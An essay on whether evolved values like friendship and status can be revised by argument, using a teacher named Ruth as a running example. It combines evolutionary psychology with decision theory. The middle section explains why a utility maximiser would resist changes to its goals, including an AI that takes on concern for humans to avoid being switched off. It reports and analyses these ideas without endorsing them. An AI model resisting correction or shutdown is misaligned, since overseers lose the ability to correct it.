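# Are evolved human values such as friendship and status fixed, or can argument revise them?

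## What it means to call friendship and status evolved values

Friendship and social status are among the things people most often want for their own sake. Many psychologists and biologists think people want them partly because, through human prehistory, those who had allies and the respect of their group survived and reproduced better than those who had neither. This raises the question of whether a good argument can change what a person wants, or only show her better ways to get what she already wants because of her ancestry. Decision theorists have a model in which the answer is clear, because an agent that scores every outcome on one fixed scale would resist any change to the scale. They call this tendency goal preservation. Humans may not work like that, and for them the answer depends on which part of a person the argument would have to change.

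Suppose a schoolteacher, Ruth, has close friends at work and also wants her colleagues to think she is the best teacher in the school. A friend argues that she should stop caring about her standing. The friend says that standing is relative, so Ruth can come first only if someone else comes second, and that the colleagues she wants to impress spend little time thinking about her. Ruth is convinced. What might now be different about her?

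One of Ruth's beliefs may have changed. She used to think her colleagues kept a running tally of who taught best, and now she thinks they don't. Her plans may have changed, so that she drops her application to be head of department or decides to earn people's regard by running the school play instead. Her behaviour may have changed, so that she no longer mentions her exam results in the staff room. An endorsed desire, meaning a desire she wants to have, may have changed. She still feels a pang when the head praises someone else, but she used to take it for healthy ambition and now treats it as an urge she would rather be without. Or the drive itself may have changed, so that praise from people she admires no longer pleases her and a snub no longer stings.

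These can change separately. If Ruth goes quiet about her exam results, an observer can't tell whether she has stopped caring, is resisting the urge to boast, or has realized that boasting was losing her the respect she still wants. Two people could agree on everything that happened to Ruth and still disagree about whether her values changed, if one uses "values" to mean her endorsed desires and the other uses it to mean her drives.

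### Some terms

Here, a value is something that a person cares about and that guides her choices, whether or not she could state it. Ruth's loyalty to her oldest friends is an example. An innate drive is an inherited disposition to find certain things rewarding or aversive. The clearest example is the aversion to pain. An innate drive to be liked is more disputed. Steven Byrnes has proposed one such drive, "Approval Reward", which would make it rewarding to have the approval of people one admires.

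A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something she wants only because it leads to something else she wants. Instrumental values therefore change with beliefs about what causes what. Ruth probably wants her friends' company for its own sake, but she wants to be head of department because she thinks it will make people respect her. If she learned that the staff despise whoever holds the post, she would stop wanting it but would care about respect as much as before. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a man who wants to give his sister penicillin. If he became convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her, because he would still want her to live.

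People can't easily tell which of their own values are terminal and which are instrumental, because both kinds feel like simply wanting something. Yudkowsky calls attempts to sort them "error-prone projects of cognitive archaeology". Ruth, for example, can only guess whether she would still want her colleagues' respect if it never brought her a better timetable or an invitation to anything. The Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, a reference entry on a site for AI alignment researchers, lists friendship and social status among human terminal values, next to survival, love and curiosity, but adds that nobody knows whether humans have terminal values cleanly separate from their instrumental ones.

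The last term is meta-preference, which means a preference about which preferences to have. After the conversation with her friend, Ruth would like to care less about her rank. This meta-preference makes her wish for rank an urge she does not endorse. She does endorse her wish for her friends' company, and she would be sorry if she stopped wanting it.

### Wanting friends is not wanting descendants

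The claim that a motive evolved because it helped people reproduce is about the motive's history, and it doesn't imply that the motive is secretly a desire to reproduce. Natural selection spreads inherited dispositions according to their average effects. If people who enjoyed company and suffered without it left more surviving children than people who did neither, those feelings became more common and were passed down to people today. None of those ancestors had to know or care how many descendants they would have.

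John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, argue in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox* (1996) that no sexually reproducing individual could maximise genetic fitness, because a genome contains several sets of genes and no single outcome is best for all of them. They also describe a true friend as someone deeply engaged in your survival and welfare, though not necessarily in the spread of your genes. The need for other people can also outlast the ability to reproduce. Baumeister and Leary (1995), in *The Need to Belong*, cite a study of older women in which the happiness of childless widows rose and fell with how much company they had and how good it was.

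So telling such a widow that her friendships do nothing to spread her genes wouldn't put her off them, because she doesn't value friendship as a means to having descendants.

### Friends as insurance

The simplest evolutionary account treats friendship as an exchange of favours, which biologists call reciprocal altruism. One person does a favour, the other returns it later, and both do better than loners as long as each can spot and drop partners who never reciprocate. Tooby and Cosmides thought this was the wrong model of friendship. Many people get angry when told that their friendships consist of swapped favours. They say they enjoy helping a friend with no thought of return, and they take a friend's insistence on returning a favour at once as a sign that the friendship is weak. Tooby and Cosmides treated these reactions as evidence about what kind of motive friendship is, though a cynic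 would call them self-deception.

Their alternative starts from the Banker's Paradox, named after the old complaint that banks lend only to people who don't need the money. The people who most need a loan are also the worst credit risks. Our ancestors faced the same difficulty when they fell ill, got hurt, had a run of bad luck in foraging or lost a fight. They needed help most when they were least likely to be able to repay it, so selection would seem to favour companions who abandoned them. The problem doesn't arise when help is easy to give and restores the person fully. Holding out a branch to a drowning man, for example, takes little effort and leaves you with a healthy partner. It does arise when someone needs months of nursing through a disease that may kill him anyway. Any inherited trait that got people through such times would have been very valuable.

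Tooby and Cosmides argue that people are more likely to be helped if they are hard to replace. Suppose a hunter can rescue only one of two companions. The first brings him more, but several other people in the camp could bring him the same. The second brings him less, but is the only person who can find the way home or speak the neighbours' dialect. The hunter does better to save the second, because he can replace what the first brings him. If that choice came up often enough, people should have evolved a desire to be valued as individuals, an ability to notice what they can offer that others can't, a preference for groups where their skills are rare, and jealousy when somebody with the same skills turns up.

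The theory then describes something more like friendship. If I am uniquely useful to you, you have a stake in my survival. That makes you valuable to me, so I acquire a stake in your survival, which makes me more valuable to you. Tooby and Cosmides think this loop can start small and end in very deep attachments. They also think people have room for only a few such attachments, since nobody can be in two places at once, and that the main danger is therefore ending up with no one who cares, rather than being cheated. A person adapted to those conditions should take spontaneous pleasure in helping friends.

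Tooby and Cosmides's account is attractive, but there was little evidence to test it against when they published it. They said they knew of no experiments on the specific traits they predicted, and they relied on familiar observations, such as how often people praise someone by calling her irreplaceable. The general claim that allies helped people survive is much safer than the details.

### Dominance and prestige

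Tooby and Cosmides suggest that the wish for status comes partly from the same pressure, since people would hate to lose someone they admire for a rare skill. The better-known account, by the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, begins by distinguishing dominance, which is rank gained by force or the threat of it, from prestige, which is rank that other people give freely.

Prestige needs explaining because it is not obvious why anyone would defer to a person who can't hurt them. In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White (2001) argue that people defer in exchange for the chance to learn. Humans depend on skills they learn from one another, so selection favoured learners who could pick out the most successful people and copy them. Copying works better up close and over a long time, so learners also evolved a disposition to ingratiate themselves with the people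 they copied, who tolerated their company in return for the deference. Once many people behave this way, a newcomer who doesn't know who the best hunter is can look at whom everyone else defers to.

This explains why people give deference more than why they want it, but the desire for it follows fairly easily. If respected people got help, better access to scarce things and a say in decisions, then people who enjoyed respect and worked for it would have done well.

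The two-route picture has held up as a framework, and Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025) still start from it in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, their work on social networks in rural Colombia. How much status a person can gain through coercion alone is less clear. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in humans*, point out that norms and coalitions may limit anyone who relies purely on force, and they look for settings, such as formal authority, in which the same person has both dominance and prestige. When Ruth wants her colleagues to think well of her teaching, she wants prestige, which is what most of the evidence on the status motive concerns.

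### The case that everyone has both motives

According to *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging* (Leary and Gabriel, 2022), social psychologists spent several decades mostly studying motives within the individual, such as consistency and self-esteem. Baumeister and Leary's 1995 review did much to change that. They proposed that people need a minimum number of lasting relationships that combine frequent, mostly pleasant contact with a stable bond in which each cares about the other's welfare. Pleasant contact with a series of strangers would not meet this need, nor would a devoted friend one never sees. Later researchers have extended the idea from close relationships to social connections of all kinds, according to *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Baumeister and Leary's Seminal Paper* (Gabriel, 2021).

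Baumeister and Leary set nine tests for calling a motive fundamental. It should operate in all but hostile conditions, affect emotions, direct thought, and make people ill or maladjusted when they can't satisfy it. People should try to satisfy it and ease off once they have enough. It should apply to everyone, not derive from another motive, influence many kinds of behaviour, and have effects beyond psychology, such as in history and economics.

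Baumeister and Leary's evidence for a human need to belong varies in quality, though some of it is very good. In the Robbers Cave study, boys who had never met formed fierce loyalties within days of being sorted at random into groups. The psychologist Henri Tajfel tried to create groups so trivial that their members would show no favouritism towards one another. He planned to add ingredients until favouritism appeared, but found it there from the start. Most people apparently will send a Christmas card to a stranger who has sent them one. To argue that the need is universal, Baumeister and Leary relied on the anthropological finding that people in every society belong to small face-to-face groups. They acknowledged that some of their evidence was weaker, including the evidence that people stop looking for friends once they have a few close ones, which could just reflect a shortage of time.

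Two decades later, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) did the same for status in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?* They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give someone because they think that person can help them reach their goals. Status differs from belonging, since one can love a friend without looking up to him, and their definition excludes dominance. They reduced the tests for a fundamental motive to four. Status should affect long-term well-being and health, drive a wide range of behaviour, matter over and above belonging, and do so across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

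Their largest body of data on culture comes from a survey of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. In every region, people who felt respected reported higher well-being, and respect predicted their positive and negative feelings better than the satisfaction of any other need in the survey. But the survey asked whether people felt others treated them with respect and whether they felt proud of something, and one can have both in a group of equals. That leaves open whether people want respect or want more of it than their neighbours get. *Striving for superiority*, a laboratory study with 226 participants, found that people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone had the same.

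The test about belonging matters most for Ruth. Baumeister and Leary had suggested that the wish for power may come from the need to belong, and Leary later argued that the wish for status does. If so, status is an instrumental value. Ruth would want to be admired only so that people would like her, and her friend could talk her out of wanting admiration by showing her that they already do. Anderson and colleagues think the evidence goes against this. In studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, status predicted well-being even after the researchers allowed for how accepted and liked people felt. In experiments, people were made to feel high or low in status by imagining meeting someone much below or above them. This changed their sense of well-being but not their sense of acceptance. Adjusting one self-report for another is imprecise, and imagining one encounter is very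 different from living with high or low status. Still, the two kinds of study agree, and they make it harder to treat the wish for status as just a wish for friends.

In one laboratory group, 88 per cent wanted the first or second rank, but when the researchers asked about people's real teams and workplaces, only 55 per cent wanted to be at or near the top. Anderson and colleagues attribute the gap to people settling for less when they believe the group expects it of them. They may be right. The gap also shows why it matters that, by "universal", they mean only that everyone has the motive for status to some degree.

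### Heyes's challenge

Even if the motives for friendship and status are universal, they are not necessarily innate. Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, has made a similar argument about norm psychology, the mental equipment people use to pick up, follow and enforce social rules. Some researchers hold that humans inherit specialised mechanisms for this, citing four pieces of evidence: norms exist in every society, they matter enormously, children grasp them early, and people follow them for their own sake.

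Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, accepts all four observations but denies that they support the researchers' conclusion. Societies that face similar problems of cooperation, with similar general-purpose minds, may arrive at similar solutions. Importance doesn't show that an ability evolved either, since reading and writing matter enormously and are too recent for anyone to have evolved special mental machinery for them. Early development is evidence only if children show an ability before they could have learned it from their surroundings, and adults convey a great deal about right and wrong through passing remarks and tone of voice.

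Her most fundamental reply concerns motivation. She imagines a Victorian child who learns to stand up whenever an adult comes in, because standing brings smiles and attention. After enough repetitions, standing up at that moment feels pleasant in itself, and the child does it without thinking of the smiles. In this report's terms, ordinary learning alone has turned an instrumental value into a terminal one.

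Heyes thinks most of what is distinctive about human norm psychology is a "cognitive gadget" that each child assembles through dealings with other people. She thinks humans inherit a more modest set of traits: better general learning and memory, an early pull towards faces and voices, and a greater sensitivity to social rewards than other primates have.

Her reasoning also applies to the wishes for friends and for respect, although she is not writing about them and an inherited sensitivity to social rewards would supply much of what a person needs to develop both. A motive that each generation learned anew could pass most of the tests in the two reviews, because nearly every child grows up among people who are kinder to those they like and more generous to those they respect. Anderson and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that even readers who dismiss evolutionary arguments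 should expect present-day social conditions to produce a broad wish for status. Baumeister and Leary admit that innateness is hard to verify and has no generally recognised test.

Other kinds of evidence help more. Infants become attached to their caregivers long before they could work out any benefit, and early studies linked the making and breaking of social bonds to the brain's own opioids. For status, the usual evidence is that high rank goes with reproductive success in many social species. This supports an inherited desire for prestige less than it seems to, because animals mostly win rank by force, and Anderson and colleagues exclude rank won by force. So the case for an inherited drive seems stronger for belonging than for prestige. The wish for prestige could be a separate drive, or it could develop from a general liking for social reward in any creature that grows up among humans.

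### Why "evolved" does not mean "unchangeable"

Even a clearly innate motive can have different effects in different circumstances. Selection shaped it in past environments, and people now live in different ones. Tooby and Cosmides give friendship as an example. People learn who their real friends are when they are in serious trouble, and modern life is safe enough that many rarely are. A person may therefore have plenty of warm acquaintances and still feel lonely and unsure of them. The strength of a motive can also change within an hour. Baumeister and Leary describe an experiment in which praise led children to do better at a task, especially if they had just spent a short time alone. Children who had just been given many compliments in an interview did not respond to the praise.

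A person's values can have an evolved starting point and still be shaped by persuasion, since other people's arguments are also part of the environment. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls friendship a distant echo of the need for allies in tribal life. It also traces any individual's values partly to the arguments and experiences that her society happened to expose her to. Its example is the ending of slavery, which it attributes in part to the Christian belief that God made all human beings.

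How hard a motive is to change is a separate question from where it came from, and a learned motive can be hard to unlearn. Heyes remarks that the Victorian child in her example would have found it difficult to stay seated even when told to.

The answer also depends on which of the five possible changes is meant. Baumeister and Leary are talking about the drive when they say it would be difficult or impossible for culture to eradicate the need to belong. They expect people to differ in how strongly they feel this need and how they satisfy it. Their claim also allows for a hermit who still feels lonely but has decided, on reflection, that he would rather it didn't bother him.

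What earns respect varies a great deal between cultures, but this doesn't show that the wish for status is itself a local custom. Chiefs on the Pacific Northwest Coast competed for prestige by giving their possessions away, while among the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Amazon, men who earn more money spend a larger share of it on visible things such as watches and radios. When asked how they try to win a supervisor's regard, people in the United States talked more about looking competent, and people in Latin American countries talked more about warmth, for instance staying after hours to help a colleague with a personal problem. One constant wish for status would produce this variety, because people respect whatever their own group finds useful. If Ruth moved from a school that admires exam results to one that admires kindness, she might behave very differently while still wanting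 status.

The variety doesn't prove that the wish is constant either. To show that the wish varies, one would need to find a society whose members don't much care what the people they look up to think of them. The most likely place to find one is among the most egalitarian foragers, but Cheng and colleagues (2013) note that differences of rank appear even there, although these groups often have norms that partly suppress them. People seldom make rules against things nobody wants to do, so these norms suggest that some members do want higher rank.

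## Why a utility maximiser would not let argument change its preferences

A utility maximiser is an idealised agent with two parts. It has beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number for how good that outcome is. To score an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome the action might lead to by the probability of that outcome, and adds up the results. It then does whatever has the highest score. In symbols, the score of an action *a* is

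EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, and U(*o*) is the utility of *o*.

An agent like this often responds to argument, but argument changes only P, its estimate of what leads to what. Instrumental values, such as Ruth's wish to be head of department, depend on P and can change with it. Terminal values belong to U, so argument does not change them.

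### Scoring a change of goals

Suppose the agent can change U. It could edit its own code, take a drug, or sit through a conversation that it knows will change what it wants. Afterwards it would maximise a different function, V. The agent has to score this action as it scores any other.

Suppose an agent that maximises a utility function U considers switching to another function, V. It predicts that if it keeps U, it will go on choosing whatever leads to the most U, and if it switches, it will choose whatever leads to the most V. It compares these two futures using U, because it hasn't switched yet. The future spent pursuing V can't be better by U, because the agent could take the same actions without switching, and would do so if they were best by U. The two futures could tie if the actions that lead to the most V were just as good by U. Otherwise the agent refuses to change.

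Take an agent that values only status. It expects the following results:

| | Status | Friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its goal | 10 | 2 |
| Change to valuing only friendship | 4 | 9 |

The agent compares 10 with 4 and keeps its goal. If it had changed its goal, it would have compared 9 with 2 and been glad of the change. It can foresee that gladness, but it values only status, and its future self's approval isn't status. Even a friend who correctly told the agent that it would be grateful later wouldn't persuade it to change.

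A utility maximiser would resist changes to its utility function, U, even without any special attachment to its goals or dislike of change. It would also avoid a conversation that it expected to change U, even if everything the other person would say was true.

### Omohundro, Bostrom and Gandhi's pill

The argument comes from research on artificial intelligence. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) predicts that advanced AI systems of any design will show several tendencies unless their builders counteract them. One is that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute version of the paper, gives the example of a book-loving agent that meets a malicious arsonist. If the arsonist can talk the agent into wanting to burn books, it will work against its original goal.

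Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the same tendency "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Bostrom applied this only to final goals, called terminal values here. He also thought goal-content integrity was in a sense more basic than survival. For software that could copy itself, the survival of a particular copy might not matter as long as some copy had the same goals.

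The best-known illustration is a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the version in *Preference stability*, an undated entry on LessWrong, someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill people. He knows what the pill does, so he expects that he would murder people if he took it. He doesn't want people to be murdered, so he refuses. Pointing out that he would be perfectly content with the murders afterwards doesn't change his mind.

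The Gandhi example may make the argument too easy to accept, because most people think murder is wrong and would want anyone offered the pill to refuse it. The argument doesn't depend on the agent's values being good. An agent that wanted only to make paperclips would refuse a pill that made it kind, because it would expect to make fewer paperclips after taking it.

The LessWrong user erratio asked whether anything one could say to Gandhi would persuade him to take the pill, for instance if he were the only person able to stop someone about to cause a catastrophe. If Gandhi wants as few people as possible to die violently, he should take the pill whenever doing so would save more lives than it would end. So a maximiser protects its goals only when losing them would lead to worse results by its present standard, which is the case in most situations.

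### Which goals do the scoring

The derivation assumes that the agent foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its current utility function. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) put the argument into mathematical form and found that both assumptions are necessary. Their hypothetical agents could change themselves in any way at any time, but an agent that satisfied both assumptions would in effect leave its goals alone.

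An agent that judged each future by the goals it would have then, rather than the goals it has now, would be willing to change its goals. Everitt and colleagues imagine a program that plays chess through a text interface, where a bug lets a certain command replace the program's utility function with one that gives every outcome the maximum score. This kind of agent would enter the command and then only need to stop anyone from undoing it. It would be easy to change but no more open to reason, since it would adopt whichever goal was easiest to satisfy. People sometimes do something similar when they decide that they never wanted the job they failed to get.

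Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this step of the derivation in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025). They argue that an agent can give up a goal without failing in instrumental rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines as adopting suitable means to one's ends. In a critic's simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day but not on the second, when she no longer wants to. She has never failed to pursue a goal that she had at the time.

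The critic replies that Marian made a mistake by leaving the button alone, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and knew that it now wouldn't be. For a utility maximiser this reply is correct, because U scores the state of the wall on the second day, whatever Marian wants by then. But Southan, Ward and Semler make a narrower claim, that instrumental rationality alone doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. I think they may well be right, since someone can want a thing without wanting it on behalf of her future self.

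Someone who wants to finish a crossword on Monday evening but loses interest by Tuesday hasn't let anyone down. Gandhi's opposition to murder is different, because he wants people not to be killed even in a future where he has stopped caring about it. Ruth's wish for respect could be of either kind. If she wants respect only for as long as she cares about it, she has no reason to resist an argument that would stop her caring.

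### Bargains, threats and wanting to be different

The derivation also assumes that the world treats the agent the same way whatever its goals. Everitt and colleagues build this into their model, but it is often false among agents who can tell what each other's goals are. Suppose a patron offers the status-loving agent 12 units of status to become an agent that values friendship, and can check whether it has. Changing its values yields 12 units and keeping them yields 10, so the agent changes them.

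*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes several cases in which an AI would benefit from changing its own utility function. In one, an AI promises to reward a woman called Alice if she treats it well. Once she has done so, it has nothing to gain by rewarding her. Alice foresees this and doesn't cooperate, so both end up worse off. The AI could solve the problem by visibly changing its utility function so that it hated breaking promises. Threats work similarly. Omohundro, who credits the idea to Carl Shulman, notes that an agent might deter attackers by giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm its other goals, and letting them know.

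Miller and colleagues think three conditions will usually hold when an agent changes its goals. The agent expects the change to serve its old goals, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals. If they couldn't, the agent would do better to pretend it had changed. People are fairly good at spotting false friends, so someone who wanted friends only for status might have a similar reason to come to really care about them.

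In these cases, the argument that persuades the agent is about what will happen to it and appeals only to goals it already has. But the resulting change in its preferences is real. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that at first wants only paperclips, then starts giving weight to human welfare so that its makers won't switch it off. When it later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

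Another exception Bostrom mentions is an agent with preferences about its own goals. If the status-loving agent also gave 7 units of utility to being the sort of agent that values friendship, changing would score 4 + 7 = 11, so the agent would change. He thinks something like this may happen when people who don't particularly like children decide to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. They may want to become people who care about someone that way. Ruth's wish to care less about her rank is a preference of this sort. A maximiser could have such a preference too, but only if it were in the utility function from the start.

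### An agent that is unsure what matters

So far the agent has known exactly what it values. Suppose instead that it thinks either status or friendship is what really matters, and isn't sure which. It gives status a probability of 0.8 and friendship 0.2. It has two plans, with the same results as before: the status plan yields 10 units of status and 2 of friendship, and the friendship plan yields 4 and 9. It scores them like this:

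- Status plan: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4
- Friendship plan: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 9 = 5.0

It follows the status plan. Then somebody gives it an argument that lowers the probability of status to 0.3:

- Status plan: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4
- Friendship plan: 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.5

The agent switches to the friendship plan, as it would have at any probability below about 0.54. Its decision rule and utility function have not changed, though anyone watching would think its values had. The utility function has always assigned utility to status if status matters and to friendship if friendship matters. Miller and colleagues make the same point with an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. That agent does not need to change its goals when it learns whether the conjecture is true.

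This agent should also be glad to hear arguments, whereas the agent that was certain of its goals would have avoided them. Suppose that, before the conversation, it thinks there is a one-in-six chance that hearing the argument will lower the probability of status to 0.3 and a five-in-six chance that it will raise the probability to 0.9. (These average to 0.8, as they must if its present estimate is reasonable.) It will switch plans and score 7.5 in the first case, and keep the status plan and score 9.2 in the second. On average it expects about 8.9 if it listens, compared with 8.4 if it refuses.

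People often seem happy to let their values drift. Bostrom suggests this may be because they don't know precisely what their final goals are and want their beliefs about those goals to improve.

### What the probability is about

A probability has to be the probability that some claim is true. If the agent gives status a probability of 0.8, what is the claim, and what would make it true or false?

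One answer is that there are facts about what is worth wanting that don't depend on what anyone wants. The agent's fixed goal is then to get whatever is worth having, and an argument can give it evidence about what that is. This answer works only if such facts exist and the agent already cares about them. An agent that cared only about status could agree that friendship was worth more and still pursue only status.

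Another answer is that the probability concerns the agent's own values, which it can't see directly. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), a post on LessWrong, makes this claim about people. It builds on the proposal that the brain treats its reward signals as evidence about what one values, and learns from them much as it learns about anything else. If Ruth finally came top of the school's results and felt nothing, she would have learned something about her values. On this view, the friend's argument might correct Ruth's opinion of what she values without changing the values themselves.

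If neither answer is right, the 0.8 may be a measure of how much the agent likes status rather than a probability. An agent that likes both friendship and status, but likes status four times as much, would also score the plans at 8.4 and 5.0. Nobody could tell it from the uncertain agent by watching them choose between the plans. But if someone offered to change the numbers, the uncertain agent would ask for evidence, while the agent that likes both would refuse, because the change would lead it to follow the friendship plan, which it now scores at 5.0.

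This matters because one can always describe a change of mind as the work of a fixed utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that, in the ordinary case where an agent can't modify itself, any behaviour is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns the highest utility to each action the agent takes. So somebody could say that Ruth has always maximised a function that favoured status until the day of the conversation and friendship from then on. That function would fit everything she did, but a different one would have fitted equally well if she had ignored her friend, so it doesn't explain why she listened.

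The claim that Ruth was uncertain is better than that, provided it makes predictions in advance. If she is learning what matters, she shouldn't be able to predict that she will end up caring less about status, because if she could, she should care less already. Only things that bear on what matters should change her mind. Someone who cares less about other people after a bad night's sleep hasn't discovered that other people matter less. Some human changes of heart probably look like learning, but many look more like the effect of a bad night's sleep. If we called all of them updates on hidden evidence, no counterexample could refute the theory, but it would no longer make predictions.

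### When the thing valued turns out not to exist

An argument can also change a utility maximiser's picture of the world so much that its goals no longer make sense. De Blanc (2011) named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. A utility function scores states of the world as the agent understands it, and the agent's list of what the world contains is its ontology. De Blanc imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the motion of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it can no longer score a given state.

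His worked example is much simpler. An agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, then learns that there are five. De Blanc wrote a program to search for the translation between the old and new models that best predicted what would happen in each from what happened in the other. The best translation matched left end with left end and right end with right end, and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle ones. The agent should therefore still stand at the right-hand end, which is what most people would say. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and noted that it would be impractical for large models.

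Wei Dai's *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012) applies the idea to people. Dai describes a robot that collects spare change around the house until a prankster replaces its model of the world with one based on particle physics. The new model has no coins in it, and the robot crashes. Dai says human values seem to be about oneself, other people and inanimate things, none of which is a basic item in physics. People avoid crashing by keeping their everyday model of the world and using physics only when they need it.

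It is unclear how often people have real crises of this kind. LessWrong's reference entry *Ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear example. Dai disagrees because he thinks a world of people and things without God is very similar to one with God, at least compared with a world of particles. He may underrate how much of a believer's life can depend on God, but he is right that most of what she cares about still exists after she loses her faith.

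Ruth's case could be a small crisis. If she wanted to be at the top of her colleagues' running tally, she wanted something that doesn't exist. Several things resemble it: the passing opinions of the whole staff, the considered opinion of the two teachers she admires, or actually being the best teacher. Her friend has told her only facts, and they don't settle which of these she should now want. Goal preservation doesn't settle it either, because a maximiser in her position would want to keep its old goal but couldn't score these alternatives. Its utility function covers only worlds with a tally in them.

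### Whether capable agents must have fixed goals

All of this applies to an agent that starts with a fixed utility function. Omohundro gave a reason to expect capable agents to have one. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up fuel only to end up where she started. Other people could also exploit her for money. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can avoid such exploitation only if it behaves as though it maximises expected utility. Omohundro thought that a machine able to improve itself would therefore turn itself into a maximiser.

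Others can exploit an agent with circular preferences, but this doesn't show that a utility maximiser's goals would stay the same. Circularity is a fault in an agent's preferences at one time, so an agent could have consistent preferences this year and different, equally consistent ones next year. Others could also exploit an agent that kept changing back and forth, but a single change would do it little harm. Bostrom similarly notes that inconsistent beliefs do little harm to an agent that refuses to bet or never meets a clever bookmaker.

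Philosophers have recently questioned other parts of the case. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) treats the claim that artificial agents are goal maximisers as an assumption, and adds that even if they are, they may have a rich and broad set of goals. The argument that a goal is worth preserving also relies on the idea that some actions "promote" a goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that existing philosophical accounts of promotion don't support the alarming conclusions drawn from Bostrom's argument. It is still sound to infer goal preservation for agents that foresee the effects of a change and score them by a fixed function, but which agents do this is an open question.

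People often fail to meet even the first condition. Someone who moves to a new city or has a child can't predict what she will want in five years, and people hearing an argument aren't told how it will change them, as Gandhi is told what his pill will do. Ruth might have refused a pill that would stop her caring about her rank, but listened to her friend over lunch and found a month later that she cared less. Byrnes attributes much of the difference between people and maximisers to innate social drives such as Approval Reward. Others think the difference is mostly superficial, and that when Ruth seems to have changed her values, she has only changed her mind about how to satisfy them.

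## The view that the evolved core is fixed and argument changes only the means

The idea that people change their minds only about means is older than the theory of evolution. In 1739 David Hume wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thought people could learn by reasoning what is true and what leads to what, but that this knowledge wouldn't move anyone who didn't already want something. Knowing that a bus goes to the station won't get you onto it unless you want to go to the station. On this view, when Ruth's friend tells her that her colleagues rarely think about her, this can affect what she does only if it bears on something she already cares about, such as not wasting her evenings.

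Hume's claim is about how reasoning works, and it doesn't settle whether the evolved core of human motivation is fixed. Someone who believes in a fixed core also has to believe that people inherit the desires their reasoning starts from, and that whenever a person's values appear to change, only the means have changed. These claims need separate arguments, since any one could be true without the others.

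### Sinhababu's strict version

The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (2009), claims that people act only when they have a desire and, usually, a belief about how to satisfy it. He also claims that reasoning can change a desire only if it starts from another desire. Some philosophers who call themselves Humeans accept only the first claim. Michael Smith, for example, thinks that believing an action to be right can by itself give someone a new desire to do it.

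In *Précis of Humean Nature* (2018), a summary of his later book, Sinhababu states the second claim more precisely. Reasoning gives you a desire for M when you want E and conclude that M would make E more likely, and it removes that desire only by removing your desire for E or your belief that M would help. Ruth's wish to be head of department rests on a desire and a belief of this kind, so an argument could remove it. But if she wants respect for its own sake, no argument can remove that desire, because it doesn't depend on such a combination.

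Hunger, thirst and lust are his model cases. They come and go for reasons unrelated to argument. Some basic desires are much harder to change than thirst. A mostly sympathetic review of Sinhababu's book *Humean Nature* mentions sexual orientation, which often resists methods much more laborious than reasoning. This may be the best real example for the view. Many people have had strong practical reasons to change their orientation, and have sincerely wished to, without any effect on whom they desired.

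Sinhababu's theory says that argument can't change basic desires, but it allows that other things can. A meal gets rid of hunger, and an illness or a drug might weaken the wish for company. He thinks other possible minds could work differently and presents the theory as an empirical claim about human beings, so it has to explain the cases in which people seem to act or change because of reasons alone.

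### The feeling of duty

The philosopher John Searle thinks Humeans blur the distinction between what people want to do and what they have to do. Suppose a teacher has promised to return her students' papers tomorrow, and friends invite her to a party tonight. She stays in and says she is doing what she has to do, not what she wants to do. Searle thinks it isn't enough for Humeans to say that she also wants to keep her promises, because keeping a promise doesn't feel like wanting to go to a party.

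Sinhababu answers by distinguishing two kinds of desire. A positive desire for something brings delight when you expect to get it and disappointment when you don't. An aversion to something brings anxiety when it looks likely and relief when you escape it. Someone surrounded by bees feels anxious, moves away and is relieved, and this involves no moral principle. The teacher is excited about the party, but the thought of breaking her promise and facing her students empty-handed makes her anxious, and she would be relieved if somebody else offered to do the grading. Her sense of duty therefore looks like an aversion to letting her students down.

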